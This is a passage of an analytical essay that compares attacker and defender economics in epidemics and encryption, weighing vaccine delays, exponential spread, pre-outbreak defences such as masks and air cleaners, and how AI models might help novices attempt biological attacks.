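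Time was a bigger obstacle than money. The United States agreed in August 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses of Moderna's vaccine, on top of what it had spent on development. At that price, two doses for each of 330 million people would cost about $10 billion. The International Monetary Fund later estimated that the pandemic would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion through 2024. A government would have paid ten times the price to get the vaccine six months sooner, just as the Gulf states would have paid more for Patriots that nobody could deliver.

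Delay does so much harm because infections multiply. Suppose 1,000 people have a new disease when researchers identify it, and the number of infections doubles every ten days. After 100 days, the vaccine foundation CEPI's target for future vaccines, about a million people would have caught it. After 342 days, everyone would long since have been infected, unless something else had slowed the spread.

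### The attacker's slow steps

To cause an epidemic deliberately, an attacker has to obtain materials, work with living organisms and release the result without being caught or falling ill. None of these steps gets much cheaper when computing does, so the cheap genome sequencing Tabarrok points to is weak evidence about the price of an attack. If the attacker's slow share is larger than the defender's, then by the earlier calculation cheaper computing moves the ratio in the defender's favour.

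But the attacker's slow work only has to succeed once, after which the disease spreads at no further cost to the attacker, while the defender has to pay to protect each person. If a $1 million attempt leads to a $10 billion vaccination campaign, the defender spends $10,000 for every dollar the attacker spends. If 99 of every 100 attempts fail, the attacker spends $100 million per success, and the ratio falls to $100 for every dollar. Practical difficulties in the laboratory therefore protect the defender a great deal, and anything that helps beginners overcome them is dangerous even if the materials get no cheaper.

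The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also says that AI's growing scientific ability has increased worries about such misuse.

The evidence for this comes from the companies' own pre-release tests, which cover only the attacking side. They measure how much a model helps a novice, not how much it helps a vaccine laboratory or a public health agency. "Could not rule out" is also a weaker finding than "showed", though it is a sensible reason for caution when a mistake could kill a great many people.

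Sceptics can reply that attackers lack more than advice. Much laboratory skill comes from practice, and a person who knows every step on paper may still fail at the bench. This is a good reason not to assume that a model which answers questions like an expert turns its users into experts. The argument is weaker against models that can examine a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, since that is much of what practice teaches. Vaccines would also still take months to arrive, so the concern about biology raised by Amodei, and by Hendrycks and colleagues, holds even if only a few more people become capable of an attack.

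### Defences that work before anyone knows the disease

A vaccine protects against one disease or a few related ones, so most of the work can't start until researchers have identified the disease. Clean indoor air, masks and early detection work against many diseases, including ones nobody has seen yet, so a government can pay for them in advance. The prices below are approximate.

| Defence | Published or typical price | Can be ready before an outbreak | Main limit |
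|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | $15 a dose in the 2020 US contract | Rarely | Trials, manufacture and delivery |
| Reusable respirator mask | About $30 each | Yes | People have to wear it properly |
| Home-made air cleaner, a fan with filters taped around it | Under $100 per room | Yes | Every shared room needs at least one |
| Better detection and control in 139 poorer countries | $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year | Yes | Gains time but doesn't stop the disease |

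The last price is a 2012 World Bank estimate for bringing human and animal health services up to international standards, so it covers more than detecting new diseases. At $30 each, reusable masks for 330 million people would cost about $10 billion, the same as the vaccine doses in the earlier example, but the masks could already be in a warehouse on the first day of an outbreak.

These defences also combine well. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to two others. If cleaner air prevents 30 percent of infections and masks prevent 30 percent of the rest, each person infects 0.98 others on average. In the tenth round of infection, one original case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, compared with about 1,000 without either measure. With only one of the measures, each person would infect 1.4 others and the disease would keep spreading.

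Early detection gives slower defences, such as vaccines, more time. If infections double every ten days, finding an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 1,000 gives vaccine makers another 33 days. That is more than ten times as long as Moderna could have saved by designing its vaccine instantly.

Filters and masks are less dependable than a longer encryption key. They work against diseases that spread through the air but do much less against those that spread by touch, food or insects. People grow tired of wearing masks, and many owners of buildings that need cleaner air gain little from installing filters. But a government that pays for cleaner air also reduces ordinary infections every winter, whereas a stock of masks may sit unused for decades.

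### What could reverse each gap

In both encryption and disease, a small effort by one side can multiply the other side's work. Adding 30 bits to an encryption key makes the attacker's search about a billion times longer. With disease, the attacker has the advantage, because a few initial infections can leave the defender with a number of patients that doubles every few days. A general fall in prices won't shift the advantage to the other side in either case.

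A single discovery could give attackers the advantage in encryption. It would work against every user of the broken system at once, and anyone who learned the method could copy it with almost no effort. Mathematical research has no physical steps to slow it, so AI can shift the balance faster than engineers can replace installed systems. Defenders can recover by switching to encryption based on another hard problem, if one remains and they start early enough. The joint statement gives them some warning, but it is unclear how much, because other laboratories may be close behind.

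In disease, no comparable discovery would give the defender the advantage overnight. Defenders would have to keep the average number of people each patient infects below one, which means fitting out schools, offices and hospitals one building at a time. A vaccine that worked against whole families of diseases would help more, but it would have to go through the same trials and manufacturing as any other vaccine. The gap between attack and defence could also widen if AI gave many more people the skill to carry out an attack before these defences were ready. Safeguards on AI models can delay this, but one company's safeguards don't prevent people from using a freely downloadable model that reaches the same skill some months later.
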